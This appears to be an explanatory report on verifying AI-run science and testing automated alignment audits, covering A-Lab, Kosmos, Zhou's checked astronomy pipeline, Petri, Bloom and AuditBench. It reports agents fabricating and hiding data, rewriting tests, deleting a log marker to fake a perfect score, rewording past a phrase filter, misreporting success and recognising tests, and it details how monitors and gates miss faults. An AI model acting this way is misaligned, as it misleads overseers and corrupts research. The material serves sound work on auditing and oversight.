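Hiding the test data stops an agent from fitting to them, but it does not show whether the agent did the rest of the work properly. AI agents now run whole studies, from choosing the experiments to writing the report, so mistakes can enter at many more points. In *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science*, Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) argue that verifying a discovery is now harder than producing a candidate. One of their main examples is a robotic chemistry laboratory in California.

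### The A-Lab dispute

A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, makes inorganic powders. Its software chooses recipes for compounds that calculations predict to be stable. Robots mix the ingredients, heat them and X-ray the product. If the target makes up half of the product or less, the software tries another recipe. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, originally reported that A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

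A-Lab used X-ray diffraction to decide whether it had made a target. Crystals scatter X-rays strongly at certain angles, which gives each compound a pattern of peaks. The software interpreted the pattern in two steps:

1. A neural network suggested which compounds were in the powder. Nobody had given A-Lab measured patterns for its targets, so the network learned from patterns simulated from the calculated crystal structures. One hundred versions of the network, each with half its connections removed at random, voted on the answer.
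2. A second program carried out Rietveld refinement. It adjusted a calculated pattern, for instance by changing the size of the crystal's repeating unit and the amount of each compound, until it matched the measured pattern as closely as possible.

The hundred votes were not independent, because every version had learned from the same simulated patterns. A good match in the second step shows only that the target could explain the pattern, and a known compound might explain it just as well.

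Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluded that none of the compounds reported by A-Lab's team was new. They found errors in 35 of the 36 results that the team had classed as full successes. In 18 cases the calculated pattern fitted the measured one badly, often missing strong peaks. In 3 cases the compound was already in the standard database of crystal structures.

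The most common error, in 24 cases, concerned how the atoms were arranged. A calculation might predict a crystal with magnesium atoms in one set of positions and nickel atoms in another, while a known material has the same formula and the same positions but with the two elements mixed at random. The database that supplied A-Lab's targets contains only ordered arrangements, because disordered ones are hard to calculate, so A-Lab could make the known material and report the predicted one. Five of its compounds were probably known relatives of the pigment Naples yellow.

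The X-ray pattern can sometimes show whether a material is ordered or disordered. The ordered form of one target, Mg<sub>3</sub>NiO<sub>4</sub>, should produce an extra peak at about 21 degrees, and the measured pattern has none. But if the two elements scatter X-rays about equally, the ordered and disordered forms have almost the same pattern, and even a perfect fit cannot distinguish them. Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the data from published plots, and they do not claim their fits are definitive.

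Gerbrand Ceder, one of A-Lab's leaders, replied in December 2023 with extra data that he said confirmed the compounds. Chemistry World (2024) reports that he accepted that a person could analyse the patterns better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do by itself. In 2026 Szymanski and colleagues published an *Author Correction* after reanalysing the patterns by hand. They confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes and found the other four inconclusive, because known compounds could also explain the patterns. They also dropped one more compound, which had been in the training data by mistake, and explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science.

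Leeman and colleagues found errors in 35 of 36 results, while Szymanski and colleagues confirmed 36 of 40. Much of the difference comes from what each group counted as success. Szymanski and colleagues counted a target as made if A-Lab had produced either the ordered form or a partly disordered one. Leeman and colleagues wanted evidence of the ordered form, since only that would have been new. A disordered mixture of magnesium and nickel oxides, which is a long-known material, therefore counts as a success only by Szymanski and colleagues' standard. A-Lab can clearly make many of the compounds it aims for, but the original paper gave readers the impression that A-Lab had discovered dozens of materials.

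The reanalysis also relied on the original X-ray data. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends that future projects add independent measurements of a different kind. An electron microscope, for example, can help show which elements are in each grain of powder.

### Error rates of research agents

Kosmos is an AI system that analyses data and reads papers for hours, using many agents in parallel, and then writes a report. To measure its accuracy, *Kosmos* (2025) had scientists judge 102 statements from its reports. They supported 79.4% of them, but the rate depended on the type of statement:

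| Type of statement | Judged accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature review | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |

The audit covered only 19 interpretations, so their true accuracy rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 77%. The overall rate is more certain, at roughly 71% to 86%. If a conclusion depends on three statements that are each right 79.4% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three will be right only about half the time. The audit may also slightly overstate the system's accuracy, because when a scientist was unsure about a badly worded or incomplete statement, the organisers clarified it and asked again. Ordinary readers don't get that clarification.

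Many projects fail before producing a report. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) had AI agents attempt four machine-learning studies, and three failed. In one, the agent was supposed to combine two methods, but when training hit a time limit after 1% of its steps, it switched to a simpler method that no longer tested the original idea. Trehan and Chopra also found that agents declared success when an experiment had obviously failed. These agents used models from 2025, and current ones are much more capable, so the failure rate is out of date. But it is still worth checking whether an agent changed its method, because the finished paper may not mention the change.

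Such problems are much easier to find with access to the agent's code and logs. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested an LLM classifier on four faults in research by AI systems, first with only the finished paper and then with the code and logs as well.

| Fault | Caught, paper only | False alarms, paper only | Caught, with code and logs | False alarms, with code and logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
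| Unsuitable benchmark | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misleading choice of metric | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Reporting only the best results | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |

When given only the paper, the classifier did little better than guessing, and for data leakage it flagged sound work more often than faulty work. With the code and logs, it was right 70% to 80% of the time, but it still missed a third of the cases in which a system had reported only its best results.

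### An agent that rechecks published findings

Agents can also check research done by people. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026) gave an agent 20 published papers based on a US cancer registry, along with the registry's data. The agent wrote its own code for each finding, and a second agent compared the results with the paper. The first agent reproduced 77.4% of 2,190 separate claims. A numerical claim counted as reproduced if the agent's result was within 5% of the published value.

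Most of the failures are weak evidence that the papers were wrong. About 60% of the 420 claims that the agent could not reproduce had data problems, usually because the original data were no longer available. Liu and colleagues traced 48 failures, about 2% of all claims, to the agent's own mistakes. The agent could have made more mistakes than that, because it worked from the full paper, including the results it was meant to reproduce. A mistake that happened to give the published number would have counted as a success.

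Next, the agent tested whether the findings depended on choices of method. For each paper, it listed up to 20 choices, such as which patients to include, and proposed defensible alternatives. It reran the original analysis, changed one choice at a time, and scored the effect on the paper's conclusions from 1 to 9. It gave a score of 7 or more to 55 of the 579 findings it had fully reproduced.

Experts then reviewed 10 of these 55 cases. In nine, they found no defensible alternative that changed the conclusion in an important way, and the tenth needed more work, so most of the agent's warnings were probably false alarms. Liu and colleagues take the results as a sign that these medical papers are robust, which is plausible. But the experts reviewed only findings the agent had flagged, so we can't tell from their review how many fragile ones it missed. The agent also changed only one choice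 at a time, so it would miss cases where two changes together would reverse a result.

### Invented data and cheating

Some agents invent results or get credit for a task without doing it as intended. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (Zhou, 2026) cites an experiment by Yang, Liu and Xu, who gave seven models tasks with missing or insufficient data. When the instructions forbade the models to report failure, they made up data in 57.1% of runs and hid this in 20.6%. When the models could report failure, they still made up data in 55.6% of runs but hid this in only 3.2%. Letting agents report failure is a simple way to reduce deception, but people still have to read the disclosures.

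Zhou also cites Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), who tested models for cheating. They gave the models programming tasks whose automatic tests contradicted the instructions, so a program that followed the instructions would fail. The most capable model still passed 54.0% of the tasks, sometimes by rewriting the tests. Such contradictions are rare in ordinary research, so this figure does not show how often agents cheat there.

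Even a low rate of cheating matters in a large project. If an agent cheats in 1% of runs and the runs are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 runs involves cheating. If one does, a researcher who keeps only the best result is especially likely to pick it, since cheating often raises scores.

Runs may not be independent if agents can copy one another's work, as some of Gao and Xiao's agents did in trial runs. Agents meant to check each other should therefore work separately, or cheating by one could corrupt both the work and the check.

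### An astronomy pipeline with built-in checks

Zhou built a pipeline that tries to prevent such problems. It analyses data from a satellite that measures the polarisation of X-rays, meaning how strongly the waves tend to vibrate in one direction. Much of this radiation comes from hot gas around black holes. The pipeline's agents write their own analysis tools, and every tool and every reported number has to pass a series of checks:

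1. A lead agent describes the tool it needs, and a coding agent writes the tool and its tests.
2. A set of fixed scripts, called the gate, runs the tests twice and rejects the tool if a test fails or the outcomes differ. It also looks for unfinished code and for 35 phrases that often accompany invented data.
3. A model from a different company reads the description, the code and the gate's report. It decides whether the code does what the lead agent asked and whether the tests are good enough.
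4. If both the gate and the reviewer approve, the agents can use the tool. If not, the coding agent can revise it and try again, up to five attempts in all by default. A person later decides whether the tool joins a trusted collection.
5. When an agent submits a report, a program called the validator looks up every number in it. It accepts a number only if the number appears in the recorded output of an approved tool or in the original request, or if the report says where to find it in a cited paper.

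Steps 1 to 4 control the tools, and step 5 is a provenance check, which traces each number to its source. The agents cannot edit the checks. Zhou illustrates why this matters with an earlier experiment on an agent that could rewrite its own code. The experimenters scored the agent on how rarely its model faked tool use, which they detected with a marker in its logs. The agent removed the marker and got a perfect score while still faking tool use.

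In one run, an agent calculated two values without using the approved tools. The lead agent left them out because the calculation had not subtracted background radiation, and the final report listed both as not measured. The validator would also have excluded them under its rule against numbers produced outside the approved tools.

### Sixty-five planted defects

To test steps 2 and 3, Zhou planted 65 defects in copies of the tools, including invented values, reversed signs and tests that could never fail. The gate stopped 18, and the reviewer, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped 46 of the 47 that the gate missed. Those 46 included all 15 defects that produced wrong results without failing the tool's own tests.

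One miss in 65 is consistent with a miss rate of up to about 7% for defects like these, by the method used earlier for planted signals. Real defects may be harder to catch. Eleven of those 15 were copies of mistakes that the pipeline's reviewer had already objected to during real analyses, so it was likely to catch them again. Mistakes that no reviewer had noticed could not have entered the test this way.

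The reviewer also rejected 40 of 69 tools with no planted defect. If one new tool in five were faulty, these error rates would mean that only about 1 in 80 accepted tools was faulty, but about 70% of rejected tools were sound. Approval is therefore much more informative than rejection. The false rejections were still partly useful, because most of the objections pointed to real weaknesses in the tests or code.

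Zhou tested eight models as the reviewer. Each caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 defects and wrongly rejected between 0 and 40 of the 69 sound tools. The models that caught the most defects also rejected the most sound tools. Some gave different verdicts on the same code, so an agent could get a faulty tool approved by resubmitting it. If a reviewer has a 2% chance of missing a fault each time, and the misses are independent, an agent that submits the same faulty tool five times has about a 10% chance of getting it approved.

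Simple scripts have their own weaknesses. In the tool-writing trials, the gate mostly rejected work for forbidden phrases, and agents could get past it by changing the wording. In one case, the lead agent said that tests must never generate data, then wrote a test that used made-up values. The gate rejected the test for containing the word "synthetic". The coding agent replaced the word, and the reviewer approved the test with the made-up values still in it.

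### A traceable number can still be wrong

The validator checks where a number came from, but not whether it is correct. It would accept the error margin in place of the measurement if both appeared in the same output. It also doesn't check numbers against the text of cited papers, because programs often misread PDF files. More seriously, it cannot check whether the agent chose a suitable method.

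One of Zhou's own analyses contains such a mistake. The pipeline compared the polarisation of X-rays with their hardness, the balance between high-energy and low-energy rays. Across 24 observations of four sources, it found a very strong correlation of 0.947. But gas between us and a source absorbs mostly low-energy rays, which makes the source look harder than it is. One of the four sources is behind a lot of gas, and its two observations contributed to the correlation. The pipeline did not flag this problem, though every number was traceable and the arithmetic was correct. The correlation within two of the other sources is more trustworthy because it does not depend on comparing them with the heavily absorbed one.

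In another analysis, the pipeline repeated published measurements of the black hole system Cygnus X-1. All 14 results agreed with the published ones within three standard errors, but all ten that concerned the strength of polarisation were too low. The pipeline could report this pattern only because it had published values for comparison, and it could not explain the cause. A separate project traced the pattern to how the software weighted individual X-rays.

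Earth scientists have found similar errors. *From FAIR to AWARE* (Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that calculated the water balance of large river basins without allowing for the fraction of each map cell that was land. The resulting figure looked fine, and its values were within a few per cent of the right ones. In another case, a pipeline estimated future climate change by subtracting a reconstruction of past weather from a climate model's projection. Both datasets were sound, but the difference also included the model's bias. The usual method subtracts the same model's simulation of the past, which cancels much of that bias.

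Tools that experts have checked can prevent some of these mistakes. Across seven tasks in the river-basin study, agents that wrote their own code succeeded on about 5% of first attempts, while the same models restricted to checked tools succeeded on 82%. The tools had the correct weighting built in, so the agents could not leave it out. Checked tools only help with problems that their developers foresaw, and seven tasks are too few to show how large the benefit would be elsewhere.

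### How lenient are AI reviewers?

Zhou's reviewer was strict, but other AI reviewers have been too generous. The one successful study by Trehan and Chopra's agents was submitted to Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required an AI system as first author. Two AI reviewers and a human expert each scored it 4, a borderline acceptance, and listed several limitations. The third AI reviewer scored it 6, a strong acceptance, and found no significant weaknesses. All three AI reviewers reported more confidence than the human expert. This is only one paper, and the conference had no papers with human first authors for comparison, so the conference's reviews cannot show whether AI reviewers prefer AI-written work.

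Other evidence makes such a preference likely. Zhou cites Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), who found that LLMs favour their own writing. LLM judges also overrate less accurate models from their own company, as an earlier section described. If the same family of models writes and reviews a paper, these biases would tend to raise its score. However, Zhou's small trials showed no sign of favouritism, as the reviewer sent back code by another OpenAI model about as often as code by other companies' models.

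AI reviewers can also fail to recognise wrong answers. Ding and colleagues cite the developers of ChemCrow, a chemistry agent, who found that GPT-4, now an old model, could not reliably distinguish correct results from flawed ones. Other research found that agents approve more unsafe code when someone claims that it has already passed review, so Zhou's reviewer keeps no memory of earlier submissions.

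Even a correct review is useless if no one acts on it. In another experiment that Zhou cites, agents worked on 100 tasks from published papers. In 82.5% of the analyses, the agent noticed a flaw in its own work but reported the conclusion anyway. A pipeline therefore needs a rule that blocks the report until someone has dealt with the objection.

### What can run without people?

Automation is safest for checks with a fixed answer that the agent cannot change. A script can confirm that two runs agree, that a number appears in a log, or that no test case was also in the training data. A proof checker can confirm each step of a formal mathematical proof. These checks still need occasional testing with planted faults, since an agent may satisfy the rule without fixing the problem, as happened when the word "synthetic" was replaced. People also have to make sure that the rule covers what they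 care about, since a proof checker, for example, does not check whether the theorem is the one they wanted.

An AI reviewer is useful for work too varied for fixed rules, such as reading code or finding a hidden change of method. It should have access to the code and logs. Its operators need to know how many faults it misses and how much sound work it rejects. They can estimate both by testing it on work with planted faults and on work known to be sound, but they should also have people check a random sample of the work it passes. Monitors that watch agents during alignment research need the same kind of testing.

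Some questions can be settled only with evidence from outside the pipeline. Only another measurement could distinguish two crystal structures with the same X-ray pattern, and only knowledge of the gas in front of a source revealed that its hardness was misleading. An AI reviewer might flag either problem, but its opinion would not be enough to confirm it. Ding and colleagues found nine research systems that choose their next step based on their own results. Only one had been validated against an outside measurement while doing so, and it predates LLM agents.

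People now have a larger role in A-Lab's work. In *Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis* (2026), software identified the compounds in each powder, and human experts then evaluated its results. The final analysis covered 1,000 samples. A laboratory that produced a hundred times as many would probably have to audit only a subset of its results.

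## How are automated audits of AI models themselves tested?

Before releasing an AI model, developers look for unwanted behaviour, such as deceiving users or resisting shutdown. A thorough search takes more conversations than people can hold or read, so AI models now do much of it. Anthropic has used a program called Petri in its assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute uses it too. People read only a selection of the conversations behind Petri's scores.

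### How Petri produces a score

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes the process:

1. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a short description of a situation to test. One seed tells the auditor to pose as a hospital administrator. The target finds a memo saying that managers will shut down systems that recommend expensive treatments, and a settings file that lets it switch off the monitoring.
2. An auditor model turns the seed into a scenario. It writes the target's instructions, plays the user and makes up the results of any tools the target uses. It can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else.
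3. The target, which is the model under test, responds.
4. An LLM judge picks out important passages from the transcript, then scores it from 1 to 10 on 36 dimensions, such as deceiving the user or self-preservation.
5. Researchers average the scores on each dimension over all the transcripts.

Anthropic compared 14 target models using 111 seeds, five auditors and five judges. Each target had 555 conversations (111 seeds × 5 auditors), and all five judges scored each one, giving 2,775 scores per target on each dimension.

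The average depends heavily on the choice of seeds. Suppose a target scores 10 for self-preservation on ten of the 111 seeds and 1 on the others, which give it no chance to protect itself. Its average would be 1.8, and adding 70 seeds on other topics would lower it to 1.5 without any change in the model. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds, for a total of 181. Anthropic therefore advises against reading a score as a rate of bad behaviour, and uses the scores mainly to compare models tested on the same seeds.

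### What can go wrong in the conversation

Early versions of the auditor asked leading questions, stopped after one refusal, or pressed the target until it misbehaved. In these cases the score depends more on the auditor than on the target. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the five auditors, mistook itself for the target in about 10% of transcripts.

A target may also respond to the story more than to the facts. In some scenarios, a target working for a fictional company discovered wrongdoing and could report it to outsiders. Targets sometimes reported the company even when it was only pouring clean water into the ocean and the documents said this was harmless. Anthropic suggests the models were partly playing a role in what they took to be fiction. If so, their scores may not predict what they would do in a real company.

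The target may also recognise the test and behave better than it would in real use. The auditor leaves many clues, such as using the word "curious" 233 times as often as real users do and giving some of its invented documents dates that are too old. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote the seeds and added a classifier that sends implausible messages back to the auditor before the target sees them. On Claude models, the rewritten seeds alone reduced how often targets said they were being tested by a median of 21.7%, the classifier alone by 37.2%, and both together by 47.3%.

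These figures count only targets that mentioned the test. Anthropic expects that silent recognition fell too, but has no firm evidence of how much. As a side effect of the changes, several targets took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. The transcripts suggested that some had overlooked the opportunity, which now came later and among duller material. A low score can therefore mean either that the target chose not to act or that it didn't notice the opportunity.

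An add-on for Petri 3.0 makes tests more realistic by using the instructions and surrounding software that the target model runs with in real use. Anthropic has also handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that people will see its results as independent of any AI company.

### The same target with a different auditor

Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, tested whether Petri's scores change when the auditor receives extra information. GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 each audited two targets, Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, on coding tasks. One behaviour the audits looked for was reward hacking, here meaning the use of an unintended workaround to "complete" an impossible task. The researchers ran 20 audits for each combination of auditor, target and information.

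When Grok was the auditor, giving it a real codebase as inspiration lowered the average reward-hacking score from 4.8 to 1.3 for one target and from 3.9 to 1.8 for the other. Giving auditors records of how the target had behaved on a related benchmark raised the score in all four pairs of auditor and target, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. The benchmark's abstract alone produced most of this increase, probably because it showed the auditor what kind of task leads models to cheat. Neither kind of information had a consistent effect on scores for sycophancy or obeying harmful instructions.

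The targets were the same throughout, so these differences came from the auditors. Someone searching for faults would prefer the auditor that produced the score of 6.1. It is less clear which score better predicts ordinary use. According to the judges, the codebase made Grok's scenarios more realistic, but it may also have limited the auditor to a setting with fewer chances to cheat.

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) reports similar effects in a companion program that measures how often a target model shows one chosen behaviour. One test compared a model instructed to become increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation with the same model without those instructions. The instructed model scored about 6 points higher with most of the models that ran the conversations, but only 1 point higher with GPT-5.

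Rankings can be more stable than scores. Gupta and colleagues ranked four Claude models by how much they favoured themselves when acting as a neutral judge. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), agreement was 0.66 when they changed the number of examples given to Bloom, 0.63 when they changed the length of the conversations, and 0.38 when they changed how much the evaluating model reasoned. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased in nearly every version, but the order of the other three often changed.

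### Audits of models with planted faults

Researchers can test auditors by training a model to have a particular fault and checking whether the auditors find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue reward hacking as an objective and to conceal it. Four human teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective. With only four teams, the true success rate for such teams could be anywhere from about 19% to 99%. The same people could not repeat the test because they now knew the answer.

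AI agents can start afresh as often as researchers like. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes three agents from July 2025:

- **An investigator** played the game that Marks and colleagues had designed. A single run found the hidden objective 13% of the time, often because the agent clung to an early guess. Combining the findings of many parallel runs raised this to 42%.
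- **An evaluation builder** wrote tests for a given behaviour. In 88% of runs, its test could tell a model with the planted behaviour from one without it.
- **A red-teaming agent** held hundreds of conversations in search of anything worrying. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but people had to review many transcripts to pick them out.

Anthropic had also used the model from the auditing game while developing the investigator, so the investigator may do worse on other models. Seven out of ten is a rough estimate, consistent with a true rate from 35% to 93%.

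Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom on the same ten behaviours, but planted them through instructions instead of training. Bloom distinguished nine of the ten altered models from the ordinary model. The exception was self-promotion. In the transcripts, the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the altered one, so the comparison data already contained the effect, as did some of the resting brain scans.

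*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested the audit that Anthropic carries out before releasing a model. A person working with an auditing agent examined three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and two harmless ones, and identified all three saboteurs without flagging either harmless model. By the formula used earlier for planted signals, these results allow a miss rate of up to 63% and a false-alarm rate of up to 78%. The saboteurs also had not been trained to hide what they were doing.

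### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

In the largest of these tests, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, a model anyone can download. The behaviours include flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, and quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, they trained one version of the model on conversations that demonstrated it and another on invented documents that described it. They then trained two copies of each version not to confess, one with a weaker method and one with a stronger method, which gave 56 models.

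The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always chat with the target, and in most tests it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and an LLM checked whether any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each model with each tool.

Some tools make the target model write something other than a normal reply. In text completion, it continues a piece of plain text. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message. In prefilling, it continues a reply that the auditor has started. For the assisted versions, a second model wrote a wide range of prompts, ran them all and gave the auditor the results.

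| Extra tool | Runs in which the agent found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Assisted text completion | 58.0% |
| Assisted user sampling | 53.2% |
| Assisted prefilling | 51.6% |
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without assistance | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the target's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

Petri scored low partly because its standard seeds mostly offer opportunities for sabotage, while many of the planted behaviours were milder. Each figure comes from 896 runs, but they cover only 14 behaviours, and another set could give quite different results. The scoring was also generous, since the agent succeeded if just one of its ten guesses was right. To find out how much guessing helps, researchers could run the agent on unaltered models and count how often its ten guesses happen to include one of the 14 behaviours.

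### Why a useful tool may not help the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for the difference between what a tool can reveal and what an agent discovers with it. To measure what a tool can reveal, they ran it without the agent and had an LLM judge whether its output pointed to the hidden behaviour. Some tools did well on this test but did not help the agent.

One reason is that agents barely used some tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never tried it. The assisted version worked much better because it produced a varied set of prompts without relying on the agent to do so.

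Tools can also distract the auditing agents. Agents given Petri's summaries questioned the target model about a third as often as agents without them, and missed behaviours that ordinary chat would have revealed. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, and the agents investigated these false reports.

An agent may not form the right hypothesis even with good evidence. One target wrote programs that passed tests by hard-coding the expected answers instead of solving the problem. The agent could examine this target with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a program that splits a network's internal activity into thousands of features, each active on only a few inputs. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour. The SAE did help with one version of a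 model biased against AI regulation, where the agent found the bias in 8 of 16 runs with the SAE and 1 of 16 without it.

Stronger agents will probably use their tools better, so a developer who wants to know whether a tool improves audits should test it with the agent or person that will use it.

### Testing the judge

Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared the results with the scores of 11 LLM judges. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed most closely with the human scores, with a rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. A rank correlation of 1 means that two judges put the transcripts in the same order. Because there were only 40 transcripts, the true figure for Opus 4.1 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.74 to 0.93. Gupta and colleagues had also improved the judges' instructions by studying these two models' mistakes, which may have given the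 two models an advantage.

Bloom counts a behaviour as present when the score is 7 or more, so the scores themselves matter as well as their order. A judge that scored everything two points too high could have a perfect rank correlation with human scores and still cause Bloom to count transcripts that people would give a 5 or 6. Gupta and colleagues therefore also sorted the scores into low, medium and high. Opus 4.1's scores matched people's most often at the two extremes, and the few large disagreements showed no clear pattern.

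To test Petri, Anthropic compared judge models with one another. GPT-5 gave OpenAI's models lower scores for misalignment than other judges did, but agreed more closely with them about other companies' models. The older model o4-mini gave mostly 1s and 10s and scored worrying transcripts too low. When the same judge scored the same transcripts twice, the two sets of scores typically had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Anthropic advises researchers to check the judge against transcripts they have read themselves.

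Slater and colleagues first tried Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge, but it often refused to score the transcripts. They switched to a panel of three models, whose agreement on the targets' behaviour was between 0.63 and 0.75, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement on the scenarios' realism was no higher than 0.15. Most scenarios received similar realism ratings, so small differences between the judges were large compared with the differences between scenarios. The low figure therefore does not necessarily mean that the judges were worse at rating realism.

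*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) warns against treating such coefficients as a property of the judge, because they also depend on how varied the samples are. The coefficients also do not show whether a judge is too strict or too lenient. Researchers need trusted labels to determine that, as in the sampling audits described earlier.

### Explaining the inside of a random network

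Some audits examine a network's internal activity as well as its behaviour. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can produce tens of thousands of features from this activity, so researchers have an LLM explain them. The LLM reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a short explanation, such as "words about weather". To score the explanation, researchers have an LLM use it to judge which highlighted words in other passages really activate the feature. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect predictions score 1. Many researchers took high average scores as a sign that SAEs had found concepts the network had learned.

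Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a null test of this method in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They took language models of several sizes and replaced all the numbers learned in training with random ones of similar size. They trained SAEs on these random networks and had an LLM explain 100 features from each SAE. The scores were often close to those for the trained networks. The random networks scored relatively low among the smallest models, but the gap narrowed in larger ones.

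The explanations of the random networks' features may have been correct. Even a random network responds consistently to the same word, so an SAE can find a feature that is active only on the word "seven", and an LLM can easily explain it. The score measures how well the explanation predicts the feature's activity, so a high score doesn't show that the network learned the feature.

Heap and colleagues also ran a different null test, in which they fed a trained network fresh random noise in place of each word. The explanations then scored close to chance. Anyone who had run only this test would have concluded that the method was sound. The test shows that the method does not find explanations in pure noise, but a claim about what the network learned requires a comparison with an untrained network.

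In the later layers of the trained networks, features responded to a wider range of words, which suggests more abstract concepts, while most features in the random networks still responded to only one or a few words. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that a high average score does not prove that SAEs find anything of value in trained networks.

### Replies and later controls

One way to test explanations of a network's features is to change the features and see whether the network's answers change as the explanations predict. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) does this with questions such as what the capital is of the state that contains a given city. It compares each group of labelled features with a random group of the same size from the same layers. If changing the random group works just as well, the labels do not explain the answers. A network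 with random weights could not pass this test because it cannot answer the questions.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that changing features does not solve the whole problem. They left the language model unchanged, fixed part of the sparse autoencoder (SAE) at or near random values, and trained the rest. If the usual scores measure what an SAE has learned, these restricted SAEs should score much worse than ordinary ones.

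| Test | Restricted SAE | Ordinary SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the network's activity | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Scores for LLM explanations | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding known concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The restricted SAEs could still learn a good deal. In one version, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. It could therefore turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to reach a similarity of about 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to the starting one. The small differences show that the learning prevented by the restrictions barely improves test scores, but not that random SAEs are as good as trained ones.

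Korznikov and colleagues also ran a known-answer test on artificial data built from 3,200 planted features, some of which appeared much more often than others, as in real networks. All four SAE designs reconstructed about 71% of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the best recovered 43%. The recovered features were mostly the common ones. An auditor using an SAE to look for a rarely active fault could therefore miss it even if the SAE reconstructs the network's activity well.

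Some measures pass null tests. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) used labelled images to compare trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with an untrained one and with random activity. The paper's own measures and one existing measure clearly favoured the trained SAEs, but another existing measure scored the untrained SAE higher.

### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

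An auditor's success rate on planted faults applies to natural faults only if the natural ones are about as hard to find. In AuditBench, the agent's success depended heavily on how the models were trained. Averaged over all the tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents with the weaker method of preventing confession, and in 22.2% on models trained on demonstrations with the stronger method. On the harder group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Both groups had the same behaviours, so a developer who tested only the easier models would have been much too optimistic about the agent's success on the harder ones.

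*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found that how well interpretability methods work on models with planted faults depends strongly on how researchers trained those models. To estimate how high a score could be by chance in one of its tests, the study had judges look for one kind of planted fault in models that had a different kind. This is a sensible null test, but each estimate used only seven scores. The highest of seven scores falls on average at about the 88th percentile, so the study had to estimate the 95th by assuming a shape for the distribution. Some of the resulting thresholds were higher than all seven scores, and others were lower than several of them.

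Natural faults may be harder to find than planted ones. Researchers usually plant a fault with a short burst of training on one subject, and Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that this changes a small, recognisable part of the network's activity. A fault that develops gradually during ordinary training may be more spread out. On the other hand, all of AuditBench's models were trained to keep their behaviour secret, which a natural fault need not involve. Nobody knows which kind of planted fault is the best guide to natural ones, so Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing auditors on many kinds.

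Auditors have also found behaviour that nobody planted. Anthropic's red-teaming agent found that Claude 4 models tended to drift into what the company calls a "spiritual bliss" state. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* announced case studies of models from several developers sabotaging code, assisting fraud and falsifying labels used to monitor AI. These findings show that audits can find natural faults, but not what share of them they find. Researchers could test new auditors on the same versions of these models and count how many of the known faults they find. The result would probably be too favourable, because faults that nobody had noticed would be left out.

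## What happened when AI agents carried out alignment research?

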